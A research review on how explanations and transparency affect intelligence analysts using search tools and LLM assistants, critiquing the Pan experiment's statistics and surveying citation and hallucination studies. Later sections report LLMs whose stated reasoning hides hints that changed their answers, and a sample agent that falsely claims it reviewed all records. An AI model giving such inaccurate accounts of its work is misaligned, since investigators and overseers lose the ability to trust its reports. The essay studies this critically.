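The analysts came from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service. Each had worked full-time for at least three years in a role that involved network analysis. The researchers paired people with similar backgrounds, organisations and lengths of experience, then split each pair between the two groups.

The case began with a text message, "I'll buy the gun," sent from a phone called IDMOB1 to another called IDMOB2. The second phone belonged to Dan Govey, a criminal with links to an organised crime group, DGX Bodywork. The analysts had to suggest who owned IDMOB1. The researchers adapted the story from a real investigation that an analyst had described in the earlier interviews. They sent out a briefing at least a week in advance.

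The data could not prove any answer, but one man, Paul Richards, had connections to both the phone and the crime group. The researchers expected every analyst to at least consider him. Analyst 5 did so after noticing that IDMOB1 had been in contact with IDMOB3, Susan Leech's phone, six times, and with two other phones only once each. Richards had been involved in a domestic incident with Leech, so the two might be, or have been, a couple.

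Both groups could read Pan's answers and explore the records behind them as a graph. Five analysts could also open the panel that describes each search, and the researcher encouraged them to do so. Because of Covid-19, the analysts watched Pan over a video call and told the researcher what to ask. The same researcher ran all ten sessions from a script, asking analysts what they were considering, what concerned them and what they wanted to ask next. Each session lasted up to about an hour, and the analysts asked about 14 questions each.

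Some of Pan's searches were much harder to work out than others. If an analyst asked which vehicles Person A owned, Pan looked for direct links, and the graph made this fairly obvious. If the analyst asked which vehicles were "connected" to Person A, Pan looked for a shortest path of up to three links, so the pattern of records changed from one answer to the next. If the analyst asked about "similar" people, Pan compared clusters of records by rules that depended on the question. Hepenstal and colleagues included all three kinds of search to find out when analysts need a description of the search.

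### Five hypotheses

The researchers transcribed what the analysts said and sorted their statements by whether they concerned Pan or the case, and whether they showed understanding or misunderstanding. "Ok, so Susan owns the phone" showed understanding of the case. Analyst 9 misunderstood the case, saying that Leech had been in contact with Govey when Pan had retrieved no such contact. The researchers counted statements about how Pan searched as statements about Pan.

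Some investigations took longer than others, so the researchers converted the counts into rates per ten minutes. They also counted gaps of more than three minutes between questions, which they called "meaningful delays". They then compared the groups with one-tailed t-tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction.

| Prediction for analysts who could see the panel | One-tailed p-value | Below 0.05? |
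|---|---|---|
| H1: more understanding of the system | 0.042 | Yes |
| H2: less misunderstanding of the system | 0.005 | Yes |
| H3: fewer delays of over three minutes | 0.009 | Yes |
| H4: more understanding of the case | 0.485 | No |
| H5: less misunderstanding of the case | 0.364 | No |

All ten analysts reached a hypothesis that fitted the evidence they had retrieved. The two groups asked similar numbers of questions, but the timelines in the 2023 paper show that analysts with the panel settled on a hypothesis sooner. The researchers did not report a test of this difference. After the first six minutes, only analysts without the panel had long delays.

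Hepenstal and colleagues used the two non-significant results to explain the others. In an earlier trial, people new to network analysis had misread the graph even when they understood the system. This time the groups seemed to understand the case equally well, so the researchers concluded that the differences in speed came from how well the analysts understood Pan. This is reasonable, but with only five people in each group, the tests could easily have missed a real difference in how well the analysts read the graph.

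### "Only looking for three"

About 14 minutes into one session, Analyst 4 asked Pan about connections between Richards and DGX Bodywork. Pan found none. The analyst assumed that "if it has not found a shortest path then there are no paths", which is the mistake that "No link found" is likely to cause. Ten seconds later, after looking at the panel, the analyst said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right."

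Analyst 4 then changed approach and decided to expand the graph around Richards to learn more about him. A few minutes later Pan displayed a shortest path between DGX Bodywork and another firm, Watson Custom Metalwork. The analyst saw that a limit discovered through an earlier negative answer also applied to this positive one, and planned two further questions to find any other paths between the firms.

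The missing connection mattered because Richards's link to the crime group was half of the case against him. But Analyst 1 later said that Richards did have a shortest path to "bodyworks". Neither paper explains why Pan found a path for one analyst and not for the other. The analysts may have worded their questions differently.

Wording certainly affected other searches. Analyst 1 had learned that asking about "associated" entities returned only direct links, and asked, "Can we go looser than association, can we say 'connection'". After a question returned only direct links, Analyst 8 read the panel and then asked whether anything linked to both Susan Leech and a man named Darren Smith. In ordinary English "associated" and "connected" mean nearly the same thing, so an analyst is unlikely to guess that one of them makes Pan search further.

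According to Hepenstal and colleagues, all five analysts without the panel understood the direct searches but formed an incomplete or incorrect idea of how Pan worked. Even these experienced people did not infer the limits from the answers, which weakens one doubt about the prediction from data-frame theory. Two analysts in the other group misunderstood Pan before looking at the panel but corrected themselves afterwards, so they did not disregard what they read.

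The episode with Analyst 4 also bears on the objection that transparency gives people too much to read. It is worth spending ten seconds to find out that a negative answer covers only three links. However, the researcher had urged the analysts to use the panel, and nobody would urge them to at a busy desk.

### Who the analysts ruled out

Without the panel, Analyst 3 took "connections" to mean all indirect links. Hepenstal and colleagues report that this led the analyst to a hypothesis that discounted a key potential suspect.

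Analyst 2, who also lacked the panel, concluded that the only connection depended on Govey knowing Richards, called it a "red herring" and proposed to disregard Susan Leech. According to the researchers, Analyst 2 misunderstood the search and so ignored other connections between Richards and Govey. The published remark does not mention the search, so this explanation depends on the researchers' interpretation of the session. Disregarding Leech was risky because her phone had led Analyst 5 to Richards.

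Analyst 5 also built a good case against Richards, the expected suspect, without the panel. The panel was therefore not essential for reaching that conclusion, though it seems to have prevented certain mistakes.

These episodes also show that it means little that all ten analysts reached a supported hypothesis. A hypothesis counted as supported if the retrieved records backed it up. An analyst could therefore wrongly dismiss somebody and still meet the standard, because the records that would have counted against the dismissal never appeared on the screen. A tougher test would place the real culprit four links from the crime group and measure how many analysts in each group still found the culprit.

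### How far to trust the statistics

Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one result will appear significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.01. The findings on misunderstanding (p = 0.005) and delays (p = 0.009) remain significant at that threshold, but the finding on understanding (p = 0.042) does not.

Using one-tailed tests also makes the results look stronger. Such tests make sense when an effect in the opposite direction is impossible or irrelevant, but Hepenstal and colleagues themselves cite research warning that transparency may harm insight. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, to 0.084 for understanding, 0.010 for misunderstanding and 0.018 for delays. With both adjustments, the p-value for misunderstanding is right at the threshold and the p-value for delays is above it.

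Having only ten participants limits the evidence in a more basic way. Suppose a coin toss had decided which member of each pair got the panel. Five tosses have 32 possible outcomes, so even if everyone with the panel had done better than everyone without it, the tosses alone would produce that split one time in 32, or about 3%. The smaller p-values depend on the t-test's assumptions about how such scores vary, and five people per group are too few to check those assumptions. The papers don't report how the researchers decided who in each pair got the panel.

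The finding on delays comes from very few cases. The 2021 paper counts 227 statements about the system or the case, and the 2023 paper counts 371 utterances in total. If the other 144 were questions, which matches the average of 14 per analyst, only about 12 followed a long delay, since 132 did not. The analysts' comments during the later delays suggested that they were confused about Pan, but also that they wanted to pursue lines of inquiry it could not handle. Some of the pauses may have been for careful thought.

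The measure of understanding favours analysts who have the panel, because they can earn a point by reading out "it is only looking for three", while analysts without it have nothing comparable to read. The researchers also credited Analyst 1 for saying "shortest path", which might show an awareness of longer paths or might just repeat Pan's own term. Using rates also favours quick analysts. If two people each make six correct statements, the one who finishes in 20 minutes scores three per ten minutes and the one who takes 30 scores two. Misunderstanding is the more convincing measure, because finishing quickly would make an analyst's rate of mistakes look worse.

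The same researcher operated Pan for all the analysts, which kept its usability constant and prevented clumsy typing from distorting the comparison. But the researcher knew which analysts had the panel and whom they were likely to suspect, and began asking for a hypothesis once the analysts had found Richards's connections. Asking slightly earlier, or in a more helpful tone, could have shortened some sessions. The researchers do not report hiding which group each analyst was in from whoever coded the transcripts.

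It is also unclear when the team chose the hypotheses. In 2021 Hepenstal and colleagues had already published their impressions of the sessions and listed an empirical comparison of speed, accuracy and understanding as future work. The 2023 tests used the same recordings. If the researchers chose the five hypotheses or the three-minute threshold after seeing how the sessions went, the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

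The team acknowledged that they had little data, used only one scenario, and gave analysts too little time to learn how Pan responded to different questions. Over several months, people without the panel might discover the three-link limit themselves or hear about it from a colleague. They might equally become convinced of a wrong idea of how Pan works.

Hepenstal and colleagues propose that their findings apply to other situations in which people reason about data to make complex decisions. The episodes support this better than the statistics do. Analyst 4's mistake, and its correction, could plausibly happen with any tool that stops searching without notifying the user. It is not known how often this would happen, or how much a description of the search would save time or improve accuracy.

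### What the analysts asked about afterwards

After the exercise, the researcher asked the analysts what they might need to know about the whole system. The two groups gave noticeably different answers.

| Could see the panel | Could not see the panel |
|---|---|
| "What is the actual chain of events that is happening in the background" (Analyst 1) | "where the data we are being given is coming from" (Analyst 2) |
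| "what hasn't been picked up" (Analyst 4) | "what the entities are and the keys" (Analyst 3) |
| "what the limitations are behind it" (Analyst 6) | "there will be something behind those associations" (Analyst 5) |
| "does it prioritise any information?" (Analyst 7) | "what the system sits on" (Analyst 9) |
| "the rules on what it is pulling back" (Analyst 8) | "does it do finance?" (Analyst 10) |

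Hepenstal and colleagues classified every answer in the left-hand column as a wish to inspect and verify goals and constraints, and every answer on the right as a wish to have the data explained. The two groups overlap slightly, since Analyst 6 also wanted to know what the system "sits on", much like Analyst 9, and Analyst 10 was partly asking which kinds of record a search would cover.

Even so, the analysts wanted to know more about the kind of information they had already seen. Those who had misunderstood Pan's searches had seen records, and they asked for more about records, not about how Pan searched. The others, who had seen descriptions of searches, wanted to know more about searches. In the scenario-based interviews, too, the published requests for constraints came after the analysts had read about a constraint.

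The researchers treated these answers as further support for their framework, since the groups together covered both the data and the processes. The answers also show how asking analysts what they need can mislead. A developer who interviewed only people used to tools without process descriptions might hear a great deal about data sources and conclude that search limits were unimportant, but the same people's performance in the exercise suggests that those limits matter.

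Analysts in both groups had good reason to want information about the data. During the exercise, Analyst 1 wanted to know whether the link between a phone number and Susan Leech came from her calling the police, from earlier call data or from a previous investigation. The graph let analysts look up a record's source, but they were less keen to see the graph's full technical structure. Several analysts saw no need for the points that recorded participation, one learned to ignore them, and the team planned to hide them in a later version.

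### A follow-up behind an embargo

Hepenstal's thesis, *Designing a Transparent Conversational System for Intelligence Analysis* (2023), describes a further study. According to its abstract, the study validated the findings, indicated potential benefits from using the system, and pointed to possible deployment with the National Crime Agency and others. The abstract does not give the number of participants, the tasks or the results, and the full text is under embargo until 24 February 2028.

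Successfully repeating the original experiment with different analysts and a different case would remove some of the strongest objections to it. Using the same scenario, with the same researcher running it, would remove far fewer. The follow-up adds little to the evidence until its details are public.

The abstract also states the original result more strongly than the papers do. It says that analysts without transparency could not form hypotheses "as effectively". The papers report that all ten analysts formed plausible, supported hypotheses, and the evidence for lower effectiveness is the delays and individual mistakes, such as those of Analysts 2 and 3.

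### Judging a tool from a video

Hepenstal and colleagues measured what analysts did with a tool. Evaluations that collect only opinions can reach more people or cover more features, but they don't measure how analysts use the tool. In *Human machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) report an opinion-only evaluation of CISpaces, software that lets analysts arrange evidence into maps of arguments for and against each hypothesis. It works out which hypotheses are consistent with the arguments, records where each piece of information came from, and can gather reports from the public.

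Six analysts from the UK and the US watched a ten-minute video of CISpaces. They then answered 35 multiple-choice questions on a five-point scale and 17 open questions. Most of the median answers were favourable. The analysts agreed that CISpaces was relevant to their work and could make an analysis more robust, and they generally said they intended to use it.

The analysts were less sure that CISpaces would save time. Analyst B expected that writing out every item and building the diagrams would "increase the time required tenfold", and added that analysts lack time. Pan describes its searches without any effort from the user, but in CISpaces the analyst has to set out much of the reasoning by hand. An analyst in an urgent case may therefore have to choose between a clear record and a quick answer. Several participants thought CISpaces was better suited to training or to strategic work over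 months.

All six experts considered it very important to track provenance, as long as nobody could edit the record and it appeared only on request. One explained that different reports of a single piece of information can look like several independent pieces. Another defined a robust analysis as one with an "Audit trail of the conclusion and how it was developed". Others mentioned the amount of data, the analyst's experience and how open the report was about its uncertainty, so the six didn't agree on what robustness meant.

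Toniolo and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to find out what made analysts want to use the tool. With data from six people, the results were strange. Greater ease of use and better output both appeared to make the tool seem less useful. The researchers attributed this to the small sample and advised caution.

Their abstract nevertheless states that the AI methods in CISpaces "advance performance in intelligence analysis", while the paper's conclusions use the more careful "may advance". The evaluation supports neither version directly, since no participant used CISpaces and nobody measured the quality of an analysis. It shows that six experts liked the system they saw demonstrated but worried about the time it would take. The ten-minute video also gave them little chance to find hidden limits, because the person who made it chose the questions.

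### The Scorecard Table

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) presents MAST, a checklist for rating AI systems that American researchers modelled on Directive 203's tradecraft standards for analysts. It has nine criteria: sourcing, uncertainty, distinguishing data from judgements, analysis of alternatives, relevance to the customer, logic, change from earlier analysis, accuracy and visualisation. A user rates the system on each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), so the total runs from 9 to 36.

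None of the nine questions directly covers what a search left out. The question on sourcing covers the methods behind a result, and the one on accuracy mentions known gaps in the information, so a thorough reviewer might ask about Pan's three-link limit under either. A less thorough reviewer could give high marks to an agent that cites every record it finds but never says where it stopped searching.

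In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested whether systems designed to score well on the checklist earn more trust. They built two versions of each of two tools, one with many of the features that raise a MAST score and one with the minimum needed for the task. Each participant used one version and then rated it.

READIT, the tool for intelligence analysts, grouped and summarised news reports. Twenty-three analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security had about an hour to find signs of a terrorist plot in a fictional city, Vastopolis, and write a 250-word report. The researchers planted misleading documents to make the task harder. To give the exercise a sense of risk, they told participants that the previous person on the assignment had failed and been demoted.

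Analysts with the basic version saw summaries. Those with the fuller version could also open the original documents, sort topics by how closely they were related, and read a data sheet on the models, their training data and possible biases.

The other tool, Facewise, compared two photographs to assess whether they showed the same person. The 146 participants in its experiment were airport security officers, not intelligence analysts. The fuller version added a confidence score, checks on the identity document and a page of details about the decision.

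| Average result | READIT, fuller (11 people) | READIT, basic (12) | p | Facewise, fuller (73) | Facewise, basic (73) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist total (9–36) | 27.8 | 19.9 | 0.002 | 26.5 | 21.0 | <0.001 |
| General trust | 5.11 | 4.42 | 0.119 | 4.62 | 4.18 | 0.023 |
| Trust in the tool's purpose | 4.09 | 2.77 | 0.013 | 3.87 | 3.53 | 0.093 |
| Perceived risk | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.05 | 2.67 | 3.10 | 0.021 |
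| Performance | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 | 0.505 | 77% correct | 75% correct | 0.097 |

The fuller versions scored much higher on the checklist and seemed less risky to use. General trust rose significantly for Facewise, but for READIT only the ratings of the tool's purpose rose significantly. Neither fuller version significantly improved performance. Analysts with the fuller READIT wrote slightly worse reports on average, and their mean score was below 3, the level the researchers defined as satisfactory.

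The READIT sample was too small to show whether the extra features help. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in report scores, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about two points worse to one point better on a five-point scale. The scoring was also uncertain, because the two markers agreed on about 74% of the reports. The Facewise result is more informative. With 73 people in each group, the interval runs from roughly half a percentage point worse to four and a half points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

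Both versions of each tool used the same algorithms, so the added trust did not come from better matching or summarising. The Facewise algorithm was right only about 56% of the time on a difficult set of faces similar to many in the exercise, and nobody had told the officers this. Some of the added trust may have been deserved, because a confidence score or an original document can help a person catch mistakes. Salehi and colleagues did not test whether trust matched the tools' performance, and they caution that a high checklist score does not guarantee better decisions.

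The questionnaire itself probably caused part of the gap in checklist scores, because each question described the relevant feature of the participant's version. People with the basic READIT, for example, read in the question about its sources that it showed only derived results and not the data behind them, so they were unlikely to rate it highly. If they answered the checklist before the questions on trust, these descriptions could have lowered their trust as well.

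Salehi and colleagues found that people who gave READIT a higher checklist total also trusted it more, and that the total accounted for 58% of the variation in general trust. This supports their claim that the checklist captures much of what existing trust questionnaires measure. The checklist is only partly useful to an analyst deciding whether to act on an answer, because it can accurately measure how trustworthy a tool seems even when the tool is poor.

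The companion paper on READIT's design, *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), describes an earlier test in which 43 people recruited online imagined they were intelligence analysts and watched a video walk-through of a planned version of READIT for monitoring social media. Those who saw the fuller design reported significantly more trust in it. The tool and participants differed from those in the later experiment, so the two results are hard to compare directly. The favourable ratings did not show that the tool was ready for use, and the team gave up that design partly because pilot participants and project stakeholders did not think it could become a credible prototype for real analysts.

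*PADTHAI-MM* also reports that the analysts with the fuller READIT took about ten minutes longer over the task, whereas in the Pan experiment the analysts with more information finished sooner. The amount and kind of information may explain the difference. Pan's panel briefly described the search the analyst had just run, and the analyst could use that description to phrase the next question. READIT's extra material included charts, original documents and a long description of the system, much of which had no bearing on the plot. An analyst with an hour to write a report could easily spend ten minutes on this material without benefit.

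Adding displays also gives analysts more to misread. READIT's fuller version showed each topic as a bubble, sized by how often the topic came up. In pilot tests, non-analysts assumed the largest bubbles were the most important, which is a serious mistake when the task is to spot something unusual. The researchers added an explanation to the introductory video but did not check whether the analysts then read the chart correctly. The low report scores could therefore mean that the extra information was useless or that some analysts misunderstood it.

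## Experiments on language-model assistants

An agent built on an LLM chooses its searches as it goes, so nobody can describe them in advance as Pan's developers did. The analyst has to rely on the model's own explanation, which may not match what happened, or on the surrounding software's log of each search or other tool call and its result. The log is better evidence, but it still leaves out some steps.

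### One question, step by step

*LLM Evaluation* (2026), a brief from PROBabLE Futures, a British research project on AI in criminal justice, describes an officer who takes over an investigation and asks a chatbot for the key details in the case files. The table traces an invented run in which an analyst on that case asks, "Has anyone seen C and D together since the burglary?"

| Step | What the agent does | What the analyst can check |
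|---|---|---|
| 1. Interpret the question | Takes D to be a man born in 1988, and "since the burglary" to mean after 3 May | The identifier and date in the query, but not why the agent chose them |
| 2. Choose where to look | Searches witness statements and custody records, but not officers' notebooks | The searches in the log, though the analyst has to notice the missing one |
| 3. Search | Sends both names and the date to each database | The exact queries |
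| 4. Receive results | Gets the first 10 of 43 matches | The matches and the total, if the log keeps them |
| 5. Select | Bases its answer on one statement | The text the model received, but not which parts influenced it |
| 6. Answer | "A neighbour saw C and D together on 9 May," with a link | The neighbour's statement |
| 7. Explain | "I reviewed all available records and found no other sightings" | The log, which contradicts this |

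*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) breaks a simpler case into parts in the same way. When an assistant tells a user that Alice sent three emails about a deadline, the user trusts that the assistant called the email service, that the service returned three emails, and that they were about the deadline. Any of these can be false while the others are true.

The analyst can check step 6 in a minute by opening the statement, but this does not reveal the 33 unread matches or the notebooks. The analyst can find those only in the log, and only by knowing that the force keeps notebooks, while step 5 does not appear in any ordinary log.

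### Whether citations support the claims

A citation can fail because the link is dead, the page is about something else, or the page does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 LLMs for all three faults. The models consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but did worst at citing pages that supported their claims. An analyst who checks only that a link opens a page on the right subject will therefore miss the most common fault.

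Estimates of citation accuracy vary widely. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that 40–68% of citations from three AI search engines were accurate. Among "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two other benchmarks. In one, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, which drew its 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. These results do not show a trend because the tests used different systems, questions and scoring. None of them would justify accepting a citation without reading the source.

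The same paper found that 3–13% of the web addresses that models cited were fabricated. An agent for police records can largely avoid this, because the software can reject any record number that isn't in the database. It is harder for the software to catch a citation to a genuine record that doesn't support the claim.

The closest test to police work is *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026). Gemini, Llama and Qwen models wrote six reports on the contents of phones in two controlled cases. The researchers split the reports into 612 claims, excluded 17, and compared the rest with evidence that people had reviewed.

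| Result | Claims | Share of the 595 assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 424 | 71% |
| Unsupported | 163 | 27% |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 4 | Under 1% |
| Overstated or incomplete | 4 | Under 1% |

The models rarely contradicted the evidence, but they often added claims it did not support. Such a claim may still be true, but an investigator could not put it in a statement for court. In the first case, all three models found all 27 facts that belonged in the report. In the second, the models reported findings even though the evidence contained nothing reportable. This error is easier to catch than a mistaken "No link found".

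### Whether stated reasoning names the cause

Many recent LLMs are "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. To test whether this text is a record of how the model decided, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic's 2025 study tested whether two models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). Young then tested 12 models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using five kinds of written hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged them in about 70% of those runs. The best model did so 90% of the time and the worst 40%. Larger models did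 not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

How often models reported using a hint also depended on its type. They did so 79% of the time when the hint was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% when it was a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36% when it was their own supposed earlier answer. Analysts supply hints like the last two in ordinary conversation. If one types, "My inspector thinks D did it. What connects D to the scene?", the model may favour D because of the inspector's opinion but cite only the records.

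The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same runs put the overall rate at 83%. Young got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Anthropic's figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. These models are older than the leading assistants of late 2026, so analysts should not apply the figures to a new product. Both studies still found that models left out hints that had changed their answers.

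The analyst may not see the chain of thought at all. Young searched for keywords linked to each hint and found them in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, and a short answer has less room for a mention, but the difference is too large to ignore. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the reasoning rather than the reasoning itself.

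*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that a model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful even without planted hints, which nobody would plant in a real investigation. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions and justifies each answer with different reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

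### Guesses and omissions

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, published in November 2026, reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

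Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first answers wrongly 59% of the time and otherwise declines to answer. That adds up to about 18 wrong answers, or a fifth of all the answers it gives. The second answers wrongly only 4% of the time, which is about one wrong answer. Both have the same accuracy, so an analyst choosing between them also needs to know how often each gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

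A model can achieve a low rate by often declining to answer, so a low rate doesn't prove knowledge. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. The settings may matter too, because the same page lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort.

Telling a model to decline when unsure also suppresses correct answers, because models are only moderately good at identifying their own mistakes. One measure of this ability is AUROC, the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published scores for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, cutting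 a model's errors from 25% to 5% requires withholding more than half of its correct answers. Investigators might accept that loss when deciding whether to charge someone, but not when searching for a missing child.

These tests mostly measure what a model can recall, whereas an investigative agent looks things up. The agent can also be wrong without guessing, for example by reporting "No link found" when the link was in a database it skipped. That omission is harmful, but a test that never penalises declining to answer would treat it as harmless because the two look alike.

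*DeepTRACE* found that such omissions are common in AI search engines, which typically cited only some of the available sources that supported their answers. In *Cited but Not Verified*, deeper searches made the cited facts less accurate, although the links still worked and looked relevant. An analyst should therefore not assume that a report based on 60 queries is better than one based on six.

### Asking the same question again

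LLMs can give different answers to the same question when a user repeats it, rewords it or challenges the first reply. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that tests of citations usually check whether the cited sources support an answer, not whether the model would cite the same sources if asked again. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes reaching a correct conclusion from keeping to it under pressure, and warns that people who choose a model for its benchmark scores may get a less stable one.

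Young's experiment gives some idea of how much a question's wording affects a model's answer. Adding a written hint moved models to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, about a third. Merely moving the wrong answer to the top of the options did so in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. The rate in casework could be quite different, because the hints were blunter than most analysts' questions and multiple-choice tests don't involve searching for records.

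Asking an agent the same question several times can reveal that its search varies between runs. If it checks phone records in 70% of runs, a single run has a 30% chance of missing them, and three independent runs have about a 3% chance of all missing them. Answers can also agree because every run missed the same records, so the analyst should compare the queries in the logs as well.

### How people respond to explanations and sources

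In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers counted how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

Palod and colleagues ran a similar experiment with high-school graduates, who judged answers to entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry that they mostly could not solve. Again, half the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 each saw a different display. The last column of the table for this study is calculated from its published accuracy figures.

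| Display | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | |
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
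| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Explanations that only supported the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. Sources and two-sided arguments made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, though the evidence for sources is stronger. In the second study, the drop from 53% to 47% is about six judgements out of 100, which could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues still describe two-sided arguments as the only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the model's full reasoning had the same overall accuracy, 60%, because they accepted more of the correct answers.

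Even with sources, people in the first study accepted over two-thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 people never opened a source. When people opened one for a wrong answer, they ended up correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so opening a source may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had also checked that the sources were real and relevant. Sources that don't support the claim could make an answer look better than it is.

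The best display also depends on how often the assistant is right. At Theta's 50% accuracy, people did best with sources alone. If their rates of accepting right answers and wrong answers stayed the same, an explanation with sources would produce more correct decisions than sources alone once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. An analyst may still prefer sources alone if wrongly suspecting somebody is worse than missing a correct lead.

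Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted Theta's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time) than when it was consistent (83%). Three of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One, for example, claimed that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations that come to about half. Software that tidies up an agent's prose could remove these clues.

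*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Each of 301 American participants saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that the LLM had answered correctly. People and models were scored on the measure described above, where 0.5 is chance. The three models, all now old, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on their own answers, while people who read the models' normal explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models' confidence was therefore a useful guide to which answers were doubtful, but readers did not get most of that information from the explanations.

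Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence, which helped when the model was unsure. The researchers did not test this benefit directly, but estimated it by selecting the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People's own answers did not improve, probably because they had no other source to check. An analyst who reads "I am not sure", however, can check another database.

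Showing people more detail about an LLM's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the LLM more. Scoring each step of the reasoning made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. A single score for the whole answer made them less confident in their own answers. Unlike Pan's match score, this score was about the answer itself. No display reliably improved accuracy.

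*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an LLM assistant that argues against its own answer when the user's trust is high and for it when trust is low. The paper reports that this cut over-reliance among trusting users from 56% to 42%, and under-reliance among distrustful users from 65% to 44%. This would be awkward in an investigation, because two analysts could ask the same question and get different arguments depending on how much they trusted the assistant. Each analyst's log would have to include the argument they saw.

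### Experiments with analysts and investigators

Most of these participants were members of the public answering general-knowledge, medical or exam questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton University paper, argues that intelligence analysis is not just a high-stakes version of ordinary LLM use. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) notes that analysts constantly have to evaluate how intelligence was produced as well as whether it is accurate. Analysts might therefore open more sources than the public does, but they might not, because they also have far more answers to check, often in less time.

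*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports one of the few experiments with practitioners. In it, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated cybersecurity alerts, with AI recommendations and four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 |
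| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 |

The best result came from showing a short explanation and letting people ask for more. Students and other novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, while several practitioners hesitated to trust unstructured prose. However, each person judged only four alerts with each display, and everyone received some explanation, so the study cannot show that any display was better than a recommendation alone. Rajhans also works for a security software company. The recommendations came from a fixed template, which kept their logic consistent. An LLM that writes answers without a template could just as fluently describe a change that would have made no difference.

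*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real security incidents. Summaries that an LLM wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. Working with the LLM could save analysts effort and made the summaries easier to read. The study is better evidence about omissions than the trivia experiments because the incidents were real and the readers knew which details mattered.

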